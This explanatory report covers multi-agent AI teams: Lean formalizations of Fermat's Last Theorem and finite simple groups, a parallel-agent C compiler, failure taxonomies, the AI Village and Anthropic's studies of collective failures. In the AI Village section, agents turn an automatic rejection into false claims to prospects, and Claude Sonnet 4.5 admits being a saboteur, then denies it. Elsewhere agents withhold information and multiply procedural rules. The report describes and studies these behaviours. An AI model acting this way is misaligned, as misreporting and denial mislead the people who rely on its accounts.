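A strict hierarchy leaves little equilibrium selection to the workers, because their assignments tell them which of the many workable divisions of labor applies. If the workers only return results, the orchestrator can treat them much like tools, and its problem is close to a single-agent one. But a hierarchy needs someone with authority over every agent, so conventions and mixed motives matter again when agents from different organizations interact. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) warns that such interactions are increasingly common and can produce failures that no single organization's controls can reach.

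Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says that developers often use several agents where one would do better, and that some spent months on elaborate designs before finding that a better prompt for a single agent was what they needed.

### Large proofs by teams of agents

The most impressive results so far come from *formalization*, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in the proof language Lean over 11 days in August. Martin and colleagues then repeated this with 1,000 agents (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of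 finite groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Organization | Shared graph of statements | Lead, shared database and repository | Staff direction and a written blueprint |
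| Human input during the run | Occasional priorities | None on the mathematics | Direction by engineers and mathematicians |

The first Fermat attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The remedy was Prove2Me, a platform that represents every statement as a node in a graph, linked to the smaller statements its proof relies on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could use the graph to find unproved parts that were ready for work. In the terms used earlier, the graph was common information that stayed available when an agent's context overflowed.

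The graph also made the work easy to check, because the proof could be checked one part at a time. Suppose theorem T follows from A and B. One agent can prove "if A and B hold, then T holds" while two others prove A and B. Lean checks the three files separately. T is proved if all three pass, their dependencies aren't circular, and nothing they rely on is left unproved, even if no agent has read everything. A failure can be traced to one file, so the other two agents don't lose credit for it. In the coding team of the first section, by contrast, everyone received a reward of 0 when two edits that each worked alone conflicted.

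Checking the parts separately did not remove the need for a final test. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that when the platform marked the theorem proved, an agent told the team that they still had to run the acceptance test. This meant recompiling the whole tree from source elsewhere, matching each proof to its statement, and confirming that the dependency graph had no cycles and the proofs used no extra axioms.

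Lean can't show the agents whether an unproved statement is true or worth attempting, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before work on it began. On the ninth day, a reviewer found a false statement at about 10 a.m., and by 1 p.m. the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review, but a second agent calculated a case that the first had only argued about and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

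These reviews show the limits of using the graph to assign credit. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and 29,511 of them (97%) are in the final proof, so few finished theorems went unused. But an agent that stops ten others from pursuing a false lemma adds no theorem to the graph. A theorem's place in the final proof also doesn't show that the agent that proved it was needed, since another might have proved the same thing an hour later. Counting lines would be an even worse way to assign credit, because the second Fermat proof is a seventh the length of the first.

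### What the second Fermat run changed

To test whether agents could manage without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance, Martin and colleagues told the lead agent to split up the problem and assign the parts, and gave all the agents a general-purpose database. The agents used it to share notes, record finished work and claim tasks, which settled who did what because everyone could see the claims.

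The second run was nine times as fast and used a third as many output tokens, but this does not show that 1,000 agents are better than dozens, because the model was also newer and the agents started with a list of 60 statements leading up to the theorem, a sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas proved in the first run. Neither a team of dozens nor a single agent had the same help.

A single agent would at least have been far slower. The second run produced about 2 billion output tokens, which would take one agent about 230 days at 100 tokens per second. In theory, a team has the most room to help when, as here, the work divides well and time is short. This estimate doesn't address whether one agent could have found a much shorter proof.

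One success shows that a team can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. Developers choose which runs to publish, and they usually mention failures only as background to a success. For example, Martin and colleagues mention that more than half of their 100-agent runs on one shared machine had to stop or restart when memory, disk space or processing power ran out. This is why they gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

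Axiom's project gave the agents less to decide. According to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, the project started from a blueprint and followed the original proof, with 100 milestones. The result contains 2.05 million declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems). The project did more than transcribe known mathematics, because the work also uncovered a problem that human referees had missed in a published argument for one of the main steps. The final proof avoids the problem by taking a different route.

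### When the test covers only the whole

Software has no equivalent of Lean's guarantee, though a good test suite comes close for some programs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, the agents had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

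The agents worked as peers, which went well while they could choose among hundreds of separate tests. But compiling Linux was a single huge test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with an established compiler and only a random selection of files with the new one. The random selection led identical agents to different bugs, and a failed build now narrowed the cause to a small set of files.

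### Failures in the transcripts of agent teams

Successes reveal little about how teams usually fail, so for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read transcripts, or *traces*, of teams at work. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories from about 150 traces, then used a language model to label a larger collection. The shares below are rounded because they differ slightly between versions of the paper.

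| Category | Kinds | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 5 | Just over 40% | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 6 | About a third | Withholding information, not asking for clarification |
| Verification | 3 | Just over 20% | Ending without checking that the goal was met |

To test whether the categories were clear, several people labeled the same traces independently. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where

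κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that the annotators agreed 94% of the time. They had discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions between rounds, so the figure shows that trained people can apply the categories consistently. Even a consistently applied label may not identify the cause of a failure. For example, an agent may withhold a fact because its instructions never mentioned sharing, in which case the failure could also count as a design problem.

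The shares also don't measure how many failures come from using a team. A single agent can ignore instructions, repeat steps or stop too early, and the study had no single-agent traces for comparison. It also used models from 2024 and early 2025.

Changing a system gives better evidence about causes. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* describes adding a verification step to the prompts of ChatDev and another system, AG2, and separately reorganizing the agents' roles. In AG2, a problem solver, a coder and a verifier replaced a student and an assistant. The best version of ChatDev gained about 15 percentage points on small programming projects but still failed often, so clearer roles and a final check solved only part of the problem.

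### The AI Village

Most of those traces cover one short task. The research initiative AI Digest has kept a group of agents going for more than a year in its AI Village. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours. The agents run on models from several developers, have their own computers, and share a group chat. Their goals last one to three weeks and have included running online shops and reducing global poverty.

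After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarizes the file when the file gets too long. Conclusions tend to survive this process better than their caveats. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat would have a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries.

During the poverty project, the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded it as evidence of interest and saved it in their memories to mention to others. By the end, they were telling prospects that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people. A shared record is common information even if it is false, and here it helped a false claim spread.

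Agents also trusted the group over better evidence. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Although another agent produced the timestamped logs, several agents came to doubt the admission, and the one that had first noticed it apologized for spreading unverified information. Kozobarich compares this with an experiment in which agents adopted false memories after others in a discussion supplied persuasive but false evidence. Unlike the game alone, that experiment is evidence that the group can cause such errors.

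The agents also repeatedly misjudged when to stop. When asked to think of uses for human helpers, they expanded a scavenger hunt within five minutes into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, sensors and a data dashboard. At other times they quit early, and the organizers had to add automatic reminders for idle agents. The Fermat agents could look up how many statements were still unproved, but there is no comparable count for the goal "reduce global poverty".

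The Village can't show how common such failures are, because memorable incidents are the ones that get written up. It also can't show whether agents are getting better at teamwork. New models joined while the group grew and the working day lengthened, so any of these changes could explain a difference between early and late behavior.

### Collective failures inside Anthropic

Developers can go a step further than outside observers by recreating a failure and changing one rule at a time. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) takes this approach to five problems familiar from human groups, four of which the company has seen in its own internal systems of a few to thousands of agents:

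- **Tragedy of the commons:** agents overuse a shared resource, as they did with the job queue in the previous section.
- **Rule proliferation:** procedures multiply until they get in the way of the work.
- **Coordination failure:** agents with the same goal make choices that don't fit together.
- **Information cascade:** agents copy earlier answers and ignore what they know themselves.
- **Free riding:** agents leave shared work to others.

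Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, had seen rules multiply in an earlier experiment that Kozobarich describes. Agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations, and it grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. The agents ended up spending more time debating procedure than making policy, although they had incentives to do the opposite.

The researchers reproduced the failures under controlled conditions and tested remedies from political economy on them, using different rules, processes and incentives. They are optimistic that such remedies can fix some of the problems, at least in the short run. Reproductions provide the comparison that a live system lacks, but only for failures that somebody noticed, chose to study and managed to recreate.

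Information cascades show why a rule can matter even when every agent reasons well. Suppose 15 agents take turns saying which of two modules contains a bug. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and hears the earlier answers, but not the evidence behind them. If the first two agents agree, the third should copy them even when its own evidence disagrees, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later agent should do the same for the same reason. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise their answers cancel out, and the process starts again with the next two. The group settles on the wrong module in 9/58, or about 16%, of cases, and adding more agents barely changes this.

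If the agents instead reported their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 5% of the time, and larger groups would be wrong less often.
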